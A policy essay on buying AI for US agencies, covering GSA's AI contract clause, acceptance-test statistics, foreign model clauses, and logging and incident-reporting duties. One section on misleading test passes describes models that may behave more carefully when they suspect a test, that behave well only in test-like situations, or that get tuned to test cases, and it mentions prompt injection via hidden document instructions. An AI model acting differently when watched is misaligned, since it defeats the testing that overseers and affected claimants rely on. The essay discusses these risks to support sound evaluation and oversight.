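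Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) criticized this definition as still very broad, even though GSA had given the clause a narrower title. PSC also wanted GSA to narrow the terms on ownership of data and intellectual property. A vendor could reasonably worry that the government would own the vendor's material simply because it had passed through the model. For example, if the claims reader quotes a paragraph from the vendor's medical reference library in its recommendation, it may be unclear who owns that paragraph.

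The final clause leaves "background data" with the vendor. GSA excluded this data from the government's outputs and widened the term to include reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that the vendor had before the contract or developed independently of it. GSA also excluded technical information that the system generates, presumably things like response times and error codes, which a vendor needs to keep a service running.

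This exclusion creates its own risk, because technical records can reveal a lot about what an agency is doing. A vendor that saw one immigration office send ten times its usual number of translation requests in a particular language could probably guess the office's plans without reading the requests. GSA addressed this by defining "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that either shows how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records meet this definition even if each is harmless and only the whole collection is revealing.

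The idea resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed at the July listening session. She suggested asking whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record shows it. She was pleased with the result but told Will that a lot of work remained in balancing the protection of sensitive information against product performance and vendors' willingness to sell.

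It is hard to protect an agency's secrets while letting the vendor fix faults, because vendors find faults partly by looking at how people use a product. If a model handles a particular government form badly, the vendor may learn this only from government users' records. A stricter reading of "usage context" would better protect the agency's secrets but could leave the fault in place for longer. The definition depends on what counts as a "material" inference, and vendors and agencies will probably disagree about that.

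The final clause lets other companies that provide cloud hosting, technical support, security and maintenance access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

Under GSA's term, where protection depends on how an agency sets up the product, the vendor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to do it properly. A term like this would have been useful in Ontario, where Copilot Chat protected the government's data only if staff opened it in the right browser. The vendor would have had to tell the buyer about this and provide a way to deal with it, though the agency would still have had to act on the advice.

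### Overriding the vendor's standard terms

Companies usually sell software on their own terms, which customers accept by clicking a button ("click-wrap") or by using a website ("browse-wrap"). Vendors can often change those terms later, and the person who clicks rarely has authority to bind the government. The final clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, click-wrap or browse-wrap agreement, or other contractor policy.

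If the standard terms for the claims reader let the vendor use customers' content to improve its products, a contract with the clause would override that permission for government data. The vendor couldn't restore it by updating the terms on its website. Terms that don't conflict with the clause would presumably still apply.

The override might also affect AI companies' usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model. These are contractor policies, so the clause would override them wherever the two conflicted. The March draft included a licence for any lawful government purpose, which would have conflicted with almost any usage restriction. GSA has since deleted that licence, leaving much less in the clause for a usage policy to contradict, so most restrictions probably survive. The deletion matters at least as much to AI companies as the wording on precedence, which GSA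 kept.

None of this protects data that an employee enters into a personal account, where the vendor's standard terms still apply.

### Companies further down the chain

A reseller that signs a GSA contract may rely on an integrator that built the claims reader, a developer that trained the underlying model and a cloud company that hosts everything. Much of the argument in the summer was about how far the contract's clauses should flow down to these companies.

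The June draft assigned duties by role, so a company could be covered because it had developed the model, regardless of where the data went. This made little sense for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. An integrator can build a product on such a model without contacting the developer. PSC called the flowdown duties unworkable for these developers. In comments quoted by Will, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

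GSA largely adopted it. The final version drops the definitions of the four roles and defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. The clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. If the integrator sends each claim to the developer's servers, the developer has to accept the clause. If the integrator runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the developer never receives a claim, so it has no duties under the clause and they stay with the integrator.

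The position of a company that only rents out servers is less clear, since it handles the data but may not do any of those AI tasks. At a minimum, the limit on hosting providers' access should apply.

Assigning duties to whoever handles the data makes sense for data protection but is less helpful for safety in general. If someone else runs a developer's model, the developer has no duties under the clause, even though it is best able to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

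The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and has to show that it is doing so through flowdown terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks on them. The final text calls for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors. Will presents this as more than the "due diligence" in the June draft. Wiley's October alert describes it as best efforts to conduct due diligence, which could also mean that an honest attempt is enough. The difference would matter if a developer refused to answer a reseller's questions.

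A small reseller has little ability to check a large AI company. It can get a signed statement from the developer's lawyers, which would be useful after something went wrong because it shows who promised what. But the reseller can collect that statement without checking how anyone stores the data.

### Open models

The final clause distinguishes two kinds of model that people often describe as "open". A "fully open model" has its architecture, weights, code and training data publicly available for inspection. An "open-weight model" has public weights but not public training code or data. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are fully open. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, which far more companies use, publish their weights but not their training data.

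The main contractor doesn't have to pass down the requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control when a model is fully open or a component is ordinary open-source software. GSA made no such exception for open-weight models.

This partly answered the companies that had warned about the exclusion of open-source AI. GSA presumably reasoned that outsiders can examine a fully open model for hidden problems but can learn little from weights alone about what the developer trained the model on. This reasoning has some merit, but a fully open model may never have been inspected, and few agencies have the staff to do it themselves.

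In practice, building a government product on a foreign open-weight model remains difficult for vendors. The March draft was much stricter and allowed only "American AI systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States. That rule could have been very hard to apply to a model with contributors in several countries.

### In force, but not yet a regulation

The clause is still only a class deviation. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a permanent rule after another round of public comment. GSA hasn't given dates for that. It is taking feedback through a website and doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line account of what it changed.

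A future administrator could withdraw the clause about as quickly as GSA issued it. Companies may hesitate to rebuild their data systems around terms that changed twice between March and September and could change again. But GSA can also correct mistakes quickly, and two rounds of comments gave outsiders more say than they usually get in a deviation.

New GSA contracts within the clause's scope have had to include it since 19 October. Under the memo, contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA can also change the thousands of contracts on its schedule more quickly through a mass modification, in which it sends every vendor the same amendment. When the clause was due to be part of Refresh 32, Bradley warned that vendors would have 60 days to accept or risk losing their contracts. Unlike an agency negotiating a single contract, GSA can make such changes without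 offering each vendor something specific in return, because most vendors want to stay on the schedule.

Wiley reported in October that GSA intended to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. It is unclear whether the refresh went out on that date. If it did, and vendors again had 60 days, they would have until about 5 January 2027 to accept. Some existing schedule contracts are therefore likely to lack the clause in early December, so an agency that orders AI under a schedule contract should check that the contract includes it.

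### Clauses in Europe, US cities and Australia

GSA can impose a clause because it runs the contract vehicles that other agencies use. Elsewhere, public bodies mostly rely on model clauses, which buyers can copy, change or ignore.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for its own purchases of algorithms. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published a draft in 2023 and revised it in March 2025 to fit the EU's AI Act. There are now two versions. The version for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets public benefits, closely follows the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A lighter version covers other systems, and buyers can adapt it to each system's risks.

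Both versions are voluntary, and the Commission doesn't treat them as its official position. They deliberately leave out payment, liability, acceptance and most questions of intellectual property, so a buyer has to attach them to a full contract.

These clauses have a broader scope than GSA's, which favours safety. They apply to AI systems in general, including face-recognition tools and fraud scores as well as chatbots. Their data terms are similar to GSA's. The public body's datasets remain its own, and by default the supplier can use them only to perform the contract.

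The high-risk version partly repeats the AI Act, which already places duties on companies that supply high-risk systems. It is still useful because it gives the buyer its own claim under the contract, so the buyer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. The light version could add more to suppliers' duties, since the Act requires much less for systems that aren't high-risk.

In the United States, the GovAI Coalition publishes a template vendor agreement, written by public employees, that state and local governments can attach to their own contracts. It comes with a fact sheet for the vendor to fill in about its system. The city of San José started the coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. The coalition has no authority over its members, and a city can join without using any of its documents.

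The template is attractive to a small city with no AI lawyer. It could also help cities collectively, because a vendor has more reason to agree to a request that many customers make. But it doesn't help a city that piggybacks on another government's contract, as some cities that Johnson and colleagues studied did.

Australia's model clauses come from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology. They are optional for agencies too. They cover the purchase of AI systems and also sellers' use of AI to provide other services, a case that GSA left out of its final clause. An agency that hires consultants can use the clauses to control whether, and how, the consultants put its information into a language model. This works only if the agency includes the clauses in the contract and the consultants are honest about what they use.

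There seems to be no public count of how many signed contracts contain the EU, GovAI Coalition or Australian clauses. Coalition membership and template downloads aren't reliable measures, because a buyer can drop a model clause when a vendor objects. Researchers could get a rough figure by searching published contracts for the model wording, which would be easier in places that publish full contracts rather than only award notices.

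## Evaluation as a condition of purchase

GSA's clause protects an agency's data, but someone still has to test whether the claims reader makes the right recommendations. A contract can provide for testing at four points. Vendors can submit their own test results with their bids, and the agency can try the systems before choosing one, run an acceptance test before paying or deploying, and keep testing while staff use the system.

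All the agencies GAO interviewed struggled to choose test methods, partly because AI systems need continuous testing. Agencies don't seem to publish how often their AI contracts include an acceptance test or how many systems fail one, so the argument for testing is based mostly on what a test can show in principle.

### From the bid to daily use

Reviewing test documents submitted with a bid is the least expensive way for an agency to evaluate an AI system. In the solicitation, the agency can ask each vendor which version it tested, how many cases it used, how it chose them and what the system got wrong. A vendor that can't answer has probably not tested much. But vendors choose which results to send, and a model will score too high on a public test if its training data included the questions. Even an accurate score comes from cases other than the agency's own, so a system could do well on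 a general exam in benefits law and still misread the agency's medical form.

A trial before award lets the agency put competing systems through the same cases. Maven's officials now do a version of this by giving several vendors small contracts before a large one. Trials can give a distorted picture, though. An agency may not be able to send real claim files to a system that no official has authorised, so it may have to remove claimants' details or invent cases, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Vendors also have a strong incentive to put their best engineers on a trial. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on GSA's clause, adds that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the service the buyer will use behaves.

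The acceptance test is the best time to insist on a pass mark, because the agency has one system in its final set-up, connected to its own records, and the vendor still wants to be paid. However, agencies mostly buy AI as a service, as they did in most of the contracts GAO studied in depth. When a vendor bills by use, there may be no single delivery to accept or reject. The contract then has to provide for that decision, for instance by giving the agency a first month in which it can run its test and leave without penalty if the system fails.

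Only repeat tests can catch a system that gets worse after the agency has accepted it. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of the vendor's service affects results more than the quality of the algorithms. If they are right, repeat checks should also cover service, such as how fast the vendor fixes reported faults. OMB encourages agencies to put such checks in a "quality assurance surveillance plan", which sets out how an agency will inspect a contractor's work. The plan needs a budget and a responsible person every year, long after the team that bought the system has moved on, and I expect many agencies to let it lapse.

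### Who has the skill

Testing a claims reader takes two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. Experienced claims examiners know which recommendation is right, while a statistician or data scientist knows how many cases to use, how to choose them and how much a result proves. The benefits agency already employs examiners, but agencies told GAO that they lack technical staff.

An agency can hire an outside firm to test an AI system. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is setting up AI infrastructure for the Defense Department, includes a contract for test and evaluation services. An outside tester helps because it doesn't profit from the sale, provided the agency checks that the tester and the vendor don't depend on each other for business.

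Agencies can also use results from general tests run by others, such as GSA's tests of the models on USAi. The government's specialist evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to GAO, the center intends to work with agencies and companies on security evaluations and to develop methods for others to use in evaluating AI systems. GAO describes this as a government-wide initiative and gives no example of the center testing a system for a particular purchase. The benefits agency might learn from this kind of work that a model is easy to trick with instructions hidden in a document, but it would still have to run its own test on claims.

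The National AI Center, another Commerce Department office, opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to help American AI companies export. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that Commerce's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, has since said the center could act as an evaluative front end for federal buyers, and that the department wants GSA as a partner. GSA's experience would help. But an office whose main job is helping companies sell is badly placed to warn buyers that a company's product isn't good enough, so agencies shouldn't treat its view as an independent test.

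### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the benefits agency will accept the claims reader only if it makes the wrong recommendation in fewer than 2% of claims. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen claims is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 2%, this chance first drops below 5% at 149 claims. So if the agency tests 149 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%.

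The 95% means that a system with an error rate of 2% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system the agency tested is good, which also depends on how good the systems on the market are.

The 149-claim test is short, but a system with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, passes it only about 22% of the time. The agency would reject most such systems or come under pressure to waive the result. A longer test that allows a few errors is much better at separating acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. If the agency uses 500 claims and allows up to four errors, a system with a 2% error rate passes about 3% of the time and one with a 0.5% error rate about 89%.

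| True error rate | Chance of passing with 149 claims and no errors | Chance of passing with 500 claims and up to four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 89% |
| 1% | 22% | 44% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% |

Even the longer test rejects a 1% system more than half the time. A vendor that understands these numbers will want its system to be well below the limit before agreeing to the test, which benefits the agency.

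The contract should also limit how many times a vendor can retake the test. A system that gets 2% of claims wrong has about a 29% chance of passing the 500-claim test at least once in 12 attempts, if each attempt uses different claims.

These figures assume that the agency knows the right answer to every claim, which is often untrue because examiners disagree and make mistakes. If the agency's answers are wrong in 2% of claims, a perfect system will appear to be wrong in those claims and will pass the longer test only about 3% of the time. A second examiner should therefore review every claim where the system's answer differs from the agency's before anyone counts it as an error. The contract should specify who decides when the vendor disputes the result.

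The choice of claims matters as much as the number. GAO says that test data should be large enough to give statistically relevant results and should represent the whole data set. But a test on a representative sample can still miss a serious problem. Suppose that 2% of claimants apply in Spanish, and that the system gets a fifth of their claims wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 0.4%, and it passes the 500-claim test about 95% of the time, because the sample contains only about ten claims in Spanish. To catch this, the agency would need a separate sample, with its own pass mark, for claims in Spanish and for each other group it has reason to worry about.

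Examiners' time is probably the main cost. If it takes half an hour to decide a claim carefully, 500 claims take 250 hours. That is reasonable for a system that will read tens of thousands of claims, but far too much for a chatbot that gives out office opening times.

### The right to test in GSA's clause

GSA's clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as Will reported. The last category is broad enough to include the 500-claim test. According to Zava, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces to do so. Testing the system in that form is important because the same model can behave very differently once a vendor has added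 its own instructions, filters and reference documents.

Automated tests suit recommendations to approve or reject better than drafted letters, because a computer can compare a recommendation with the right answer. Since the agency owns the letters, it can presumably have its staff grade them too.

The clause gives agencies a right to test, but a vendor whose system does badly has not necessarily broken the contract, because the vendor owes only reasonable efforts on accuracy. The agency can stop using the system, because the clause lets the government suspend use at any time. (The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems.) An agency that also wants a free repair or its money back after a failed test should write the pass mark and the remedy into its own order.

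One of the listed factors, "unsolicited ideological content", is much harder to test fairly. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise, but that she didn't know exactly what the term means. An agency can set a pass mark for wrong recommendations, but it can't set a fair one for an undefined term, so a vendor could fail because an official dislikes an answer. Vendors must also supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA has cut the list of principles from the clause.

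It is harder to decide how much a vendor should know about the tests. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft let the government run its assessments without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action. But PilieroMazza noted that the same draft required the government to disclose enough for the vendor to fix an alleged performance problem. Both terms make sense, since secrecy stops vendors from preparing for specific questions, and a vendor needs more than a score to repair a fault. An agency can usually satisfy both by giving the vendor the failed cases and replacing them with new ones before the next test.

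The clause also requires vendors to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the outputs less truthful or the system perform worse. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what negative effects it found. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning, and claims staff could rely on worse recommendations for weeks before anyone tells them.

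Vendors also have an incentive not to look for harm, because their seven days start only once they identify it. To address this, the June draft required vendors to check system outputs regularly against verified factual sources, according to Venable, but it excluded outputs that belong to the government. That check would not have covered recommendations on actual claims, so the agency would still have needed its own tests.

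### The duty to test in the EU's clauses

GSA's clause gives the buyer a right to test, while the EU's model clauses for high-risk AI make the supplier do more of the testing. They build on the EU's AI Act, which requires the company behind a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds that the company has set in advance. The model clauses also require the supplier to test the system before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and to document the tests.

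This arrangement is better for a small public body with no data scientists, which would get some evidence without doing technical work. But suppliers assess their own systems, and a supplier that sets a lenient threshold can honestly meet it and still deliver a system the buyer would have rejected. The clauses leave acceptance to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that wants the right to refuse a system based on the buyer's own test has to add it.

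The two approaches would work well together. The supplier could test the system and hand over the results, and the buyer could then repeat a sample of the tests on cases the supplier has never seen. If the buyer finds a much higher error rate than the supplier did, the system may be less reliable than reported, and the supplier's testing may be less trustworthy.

### When the vendor updates the model every month

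An acceptance test covers only the version tested. If the vendor later changes the model, the result may no longer hold, and the version number does not show how much has changed.

Under GSA's clause, a vendor that wants to discontinue or replace a model must first make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old model. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a vendor released a minor version every month, these evaluation periods would take up 180 days a year. If a vendor changes a model without replacing it, the agency may learn of the change only through the seven-day notice, and only if the vendor finds that the change did harm.

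Suppose the agency repeats the 500-claim test on each monthly version. A system that stays at a 0.5% error rate passes each test about 89% of the time, but passes all 12 in a year only about 25% of the time. In the other 75% or so of years, the agency would wrongly reject at least one good version. After a few false alarms, staff would probably start to ignore the results.

A second test on 500 new claims after each failure cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting a good version at some point in the year from about 75% to about 13%. It also raises the chance that a system with a 2% error rate passes in a given month from about 3% to about 5.5%.

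The larger problem is labour. If examiners decide 500 new claims a month at half an hour each, they spend 3,000 hours a year on testing, which is well over one full-time job. During the access window, the agency can instead run the old and new versions side by side on, say, 5,000 recent claims without working out the right answers first. If the two versions disagree on 50 of them, examiners need to decide only those 50, which takes about 25 hours. If the new version is wrong in most of the 50, it is worse than the old one. Zava recommends a similar comparison that also covers response times and the cost of each completed task.

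The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, so the agency should still run the full test, perhaps once a year and after every major version.

An agency could avoid some of this work by negotiating to stay on one version until the developer retired it, but it would miss improvements, including security fixes. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down also on 30 November. A team that used both would have had to rebuild its tests while evaluating the replacement model.

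An agency that buys through an integrator has even less control. When another company decides to retire the model, the clause requires the integrator only to tell the agency within five business days of finding out, and to make best efforts to provide access to the successor once one exists. An agency with a high-impact system should therefore ask, before award, which company decides when the model changes and how much notice it normally gives.

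### When a passed test misleads

Misleading passes probably happen most often because the test cases don't resemble real ones. FEMA officials expected their damage-assessment model to have accuracy problems with images from regions it wasn't trained on. A system that reads claims could have similar trouble when the agency redesigns a form or a recession brings in claimants with different work histories.

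The best remedy is to let the system read new claims for a month while examiners decide them without seeing its recommendations. The agency can then compare the recommendations with the examiners' decisions. The claims are real and current, and no claimant suffers if the system is wrong. The trial doesn't show how examiners will behave once they can see the recommendations, though, and some may accept errors they would otherwise have caught. It also delays a good system by a month, which matters when claimants are waiting.

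Vendors may also tune their systems to the test. To prevent this, OMB has agencies test on data that the vendor can't see. This is hard when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every test claim then passes through them. GSA's clause helps a little, since the test claims are government data and the vendor may not use them to train models for other customers. But the agency would have trouble noticing a breach. A better safeguard is to replace some of the test claims each time and compare the results on old and new claims. If the system makes few errors on old claims and many on new ones of the same kind, somebody has probably tuned it to the old ones.

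A model may also suspect that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test may pass and then behave worse with real claimants.

The risk that a system will do something it shouldn't when its inputs suggest nobody is checking is probably minor for a claims reader that only makes recommendations. There is little apparent reason for a model to misread a claim on purpose, and comparing its answers with examiners' decisions would reveal such errors. The risk matters more if the agency lets the system act, for example by opening other people's files or sending letters, and a few hundred test cases can't establish whether the system would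 misuse that access.

Agencies can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real records, sending them through the same route as ordinary claims and mixing them into a normal day's work. They can also check a random sample of the system's live work to see whether it performs as well as it did in the test. An obviously artificial test is easier to organise, but it gives the model more clues that it is being tested.

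None of this would rule out a model that behaves well in every situation resembling a test but badly in others. Agencies can't test for that directly, so they should also limit what the system can do. If the claims reader can open only the file it is processing and can't send anything outside the agency, such a model could do much less damage.

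## Logs and incident reports as contract duties

A system can pass every test and still go wrong in use. To find out what happened, an agency needs a log, an automatic record of what the system did, and usually facts that only the vendor has. The agency can count on getting the log and these facts only if the contract requires them.

Suppose the benefits agency also runs a chatbot on its website that tells people whether they are likely to qualify. On 1 March the vendor updates the model without telling anyone. The new version wrongly tells some people with part-time jobs that they can't claim, and nobody at the agency notices until 22 March.

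### What a log has to hold

An investigation might start with one man who says the chatbot told him not to apply. To find his conversation, the agency needs the time and some way of identifying the user. It also needs the exact question and answer. Asking the chatbot again won't show what it told him, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the vendor may have replaced the version he used.

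The log should also record which version of the model answered and how the vendor had set it up, including any hidden instructions, filters and reference documents. If the vendor rewrote the instructions on the same day as it changed the model, a log with only the version number would lead investigators to blame the model, even if a badly worded instruction caused the error. If the chatbot can search or take actions, the log should include those steps too, because the chatbot may have correctly read a page that was two years out of date.

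GSA's March draft of its AI clause would have required much of this last kind of record. Vendors would have had to supply a summary of the system's intermediate steps, the reason it chose one model over another, and links to and excerpts from the sources it used. According to Alston & Bird, commenters at the July listening session warned that summaries could give a false sense of security and that the full reasoning would be better. A summary can leave out the step that went wrong, but a model's full written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer either, so the question, the answer and the retrieved documents are better evidence.

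Someone also has to read the logs. If the update made the chatbot wrong on 10% of eligibility questions, an employee who read 20 randomly chosen conversations a day would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer on the first day. If the update made it wrong on only 2%, the chance would be about 33% on the first day and 87% after five days. At three minutes per conversation, this takes an hour a day, and it would probably have cut the three weeks to a few days.

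### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Storing the log is easiest for the vendor, since the system runs on its servers, but the vendor would then be keeping the evidence of its own failure. The March draft would have required vendors to give agencies tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data, and for exporting conversation histories in a format that other software can read. An agency that exports its log every day doesn't have to rely on the vendor to hand it over later.

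Storing the logs is cheap, since 200 chatbot conversations a day of about 1,000 words each would add up to less than half a gigabyte of text a year. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete them early, because people tell a benefits chatbot about their illnesses, debts and divorces. The US Privacy Act allows agencies to keep only the personal information that is relevant and necessary to their purpose. But the Federal Records Act lets agencies destroy official records only on schedules that the National Archives has approved.

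AI conversations can be official records. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The public may later be able to read what a civil servant types into a chatbot.

The March draft required the vendor to delete all government data when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing, and to certify that it had done so. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but an agency that forgot to export its log first would lose the evidence and might break records law.

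GSA's June draft created a different conflict. Letson and colleagues list audit logs among its required controls, but these logs had to track processing without capturing or displaying government data. Such a log could show that the chatbot answered someone at 10:14 on 9 March using the new version, but not that the answer was wrong. An agency can get around this with two logs that share a reference number. The vendor keeps the times, versions and settings, and the agency keeps the questions and answers under its own access controls.

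The vendor's engineers may still need to read a conversation to repair the fault. GSA's March draft allowed this where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, as long as the vendor logged and justified each access and the government could see the log. In July, commenters were still asking for carefully defined exceptions for troubleshooting.

How long an agency should keep logs depends on how long mistakes take to surface. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs of high-risk systems, unless other law, such as data protection law, requires something different. OMB told federal agencies in 2021 to keep security logs for 30 months. Someone the chatbot discouraged in March might learn of the mistake from a social worker in November, when a six-month log could already be gone. A benefits agency would do better to base the retention period on the last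 date a claimant can appeal or ask for back payments, and to remove names earlier from conversations that nobody will need to trace.

### Why the ownership of logs became a dispute

In its March draft, GSA counted logs and metadata (records about a conversation, such as its time and length) among the outputs the government would own. The vendor would keep technical data only if it contained no government data and no "government usage context", a term the draft didn't define. At the July session, commenters asked GSA to remove logs and metadata from the definition of outputs.

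Vendors want logs so they can find faults and see where customers give up on a task, and they build what they learn into the product that everyone buys. Commercial contracts normally allow this. Tillipman (2026) explained in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the government might object because a vendor can keep a promise not to train on an agency's data and still learn a lot from "data dust", her term for the trail that people leave by using a tool.

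Tillipman also noticed a weakness that affects investigations of failures. The vendor sorts the records first, inside its own systems, and the June draft didn't require it to document how it had sorted them or what it had left out. By the time an agency asked, the vendor might have reused or deleted the records. GSA's USAi platform avoids some of these problems by setting retention rules in advance for each type of data.

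GSA's final clause defines usage context, but it excludes certain technical information from the government's outputs, which could include the vendor's first-week performance figures for the chatbot's new version. The agency would own every conversation but might have no claim to records showing when the vendor could have known about the problem.

To get the records it needs after a failure, an agency should therefore rely on a contract duty rather than ownership. The contract should require the vendor to keep certain records for a fixed time and hand them over on request, whoever owns them. Vendors should find this easier to accept than agency ownership, because they could still use their own technical records to improve their products.

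### Chats on personal accounts

All of these terms depend on a contract with the agency, so they don't help when an employee uses a personal account. The log is then covered by the employee's own agreement with the vendor. The agency's network records may show that somebody visited a chatbot, but they normally won't include the question or the answer. If the employee used a phone on a mobile network, they won't include the visit either.

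Incident reporting fails in the same way. The vendor doesn't know that a customer on a free account is a benefits officer, so it has nobody in government to tell. The employee is the person most likely to notice a mistake, but would have to admit to breaking the rules to report it.

An agency could get more reports by promising not to discipline staff who promptly report an honest mistake. Similarly, American pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The agency's promise would have to exclude people who deliberately leaked data. It would cost little, but staff would report only the mistakes they recognised.

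### What counts as an incident, and who notices it

Most reporting duties come from cybersecurity, where an incident usually means unauthorized access to a system or data. GSA's March draft took its definition from the federal information security law, which covers events that, without lawful authority, endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations of law or security policy. A vendor has lawful authority to update its own model, so a chatbot that starts misleading people after an update would be hard to fit into this definition, even if thousands of people lost money.

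Commenters at the July session wanted GSA to extend incident reporting to behaviour that the model itself initiates. An AI agent that emailed the wrong claimant or closed a case without instructions might do as much damage as a hacker, but there would be no intruder to report.

An agency could define an incident as a wrong answer that causes someone to lose a benefit, or as several wrong answers of the same kind within a week. If every wrong answer counted, the agency would soon stop reading the reports, because even a good chatbot makes mistakes every day. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but vendors could follow them and price them into their bids.

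Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported. Hackers sometimes trigger an alarm, but wrong advice looks just like right advice to anyone who doesn't know the rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The public learned about the problem from the reporters' tests, not from the city or its vendor.

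A vendor can see error rates across all its customers, while caseworkers hear complaints from the people affected. The contract's deadline for responding to an incident should therefore start when either of them reports it.

### The clocks compared

The oldest of these duties is in Defense Department contracts. Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects certain sensitive defence information, a system that holds such information, or support the military has designated as operationally critical. The contractor must preserve images of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after reporting, so that the department can ask for them. Subcontractors must report too. The department has been reorganising these rules. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026),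 one of its deviations, directs contracting officers to a revised part on information security, so the duty may appear under a different number in newer contracts.

GSA's March draft also gave vendors 72 hours to report a security incident and required them to keep the evidence for 90 days, but it counted the 90 days from the incident, not from the report. Read literally, that wording would have let a vendor delete the evidence of a break-in it discovered four months after it happened. The draft also required daily updates until the incident was over.

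Civilian agencies may soon have their own version of the Pentagon's rule. Under a proposed change to the FAR, contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report unauthorised access to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but unclassified material such as Social Security numbers. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that lawyers think the rule could arrive by the end of the year. An earlier draft allowed eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The Aerospace Industries Association still thinks 72 hours is too short and has asked for 30 days. An industry source told Starks that the 72-hour figure was largely a policy decision rather than the result of a study of what works best.

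GSA's final clause requires a vendor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The June draft required notice of any known failure to follow the clause by anyone in the supply chain, which commenters called overly broad. A data leak would presumably be a material violation if it happened because the vendor broke the clause's handling rules, but it may not be if the vendor followed every rule, so an agency should make sure that its own order requires notice of that kind of leak too.

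The EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules written with harm to people in mind. A company that supplies a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to a national regulator. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. It must also investigate, and until it has told the regulator, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

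These EU duties have little practical effect yet. The rules on high-risk systems, including the logging requirement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article on serious incidents is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

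| Duty | What the company must report | Deadline | Who gets the report | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, harmful changes | A material change that makes outputs less truthful or the system perform worse | Seven calendar days after identifying it | The government customer | 29 March, if the vendor first hears of the problem from the agency |
| GSA clause, violations | A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer | Probably no report |
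| Pentagon cyber clause | A cyber incident that affects covered information, systems or critical support | 72 hours after discovery | Defense Department | No report |
| Proposed FAR rule | Unauthorised access to controlled unclassified information | 72 hours after discovery | The agency's own contact point | No report |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days after becoming aware | National regulator | 6 April, once the rules apply and if the harm counts as serious |

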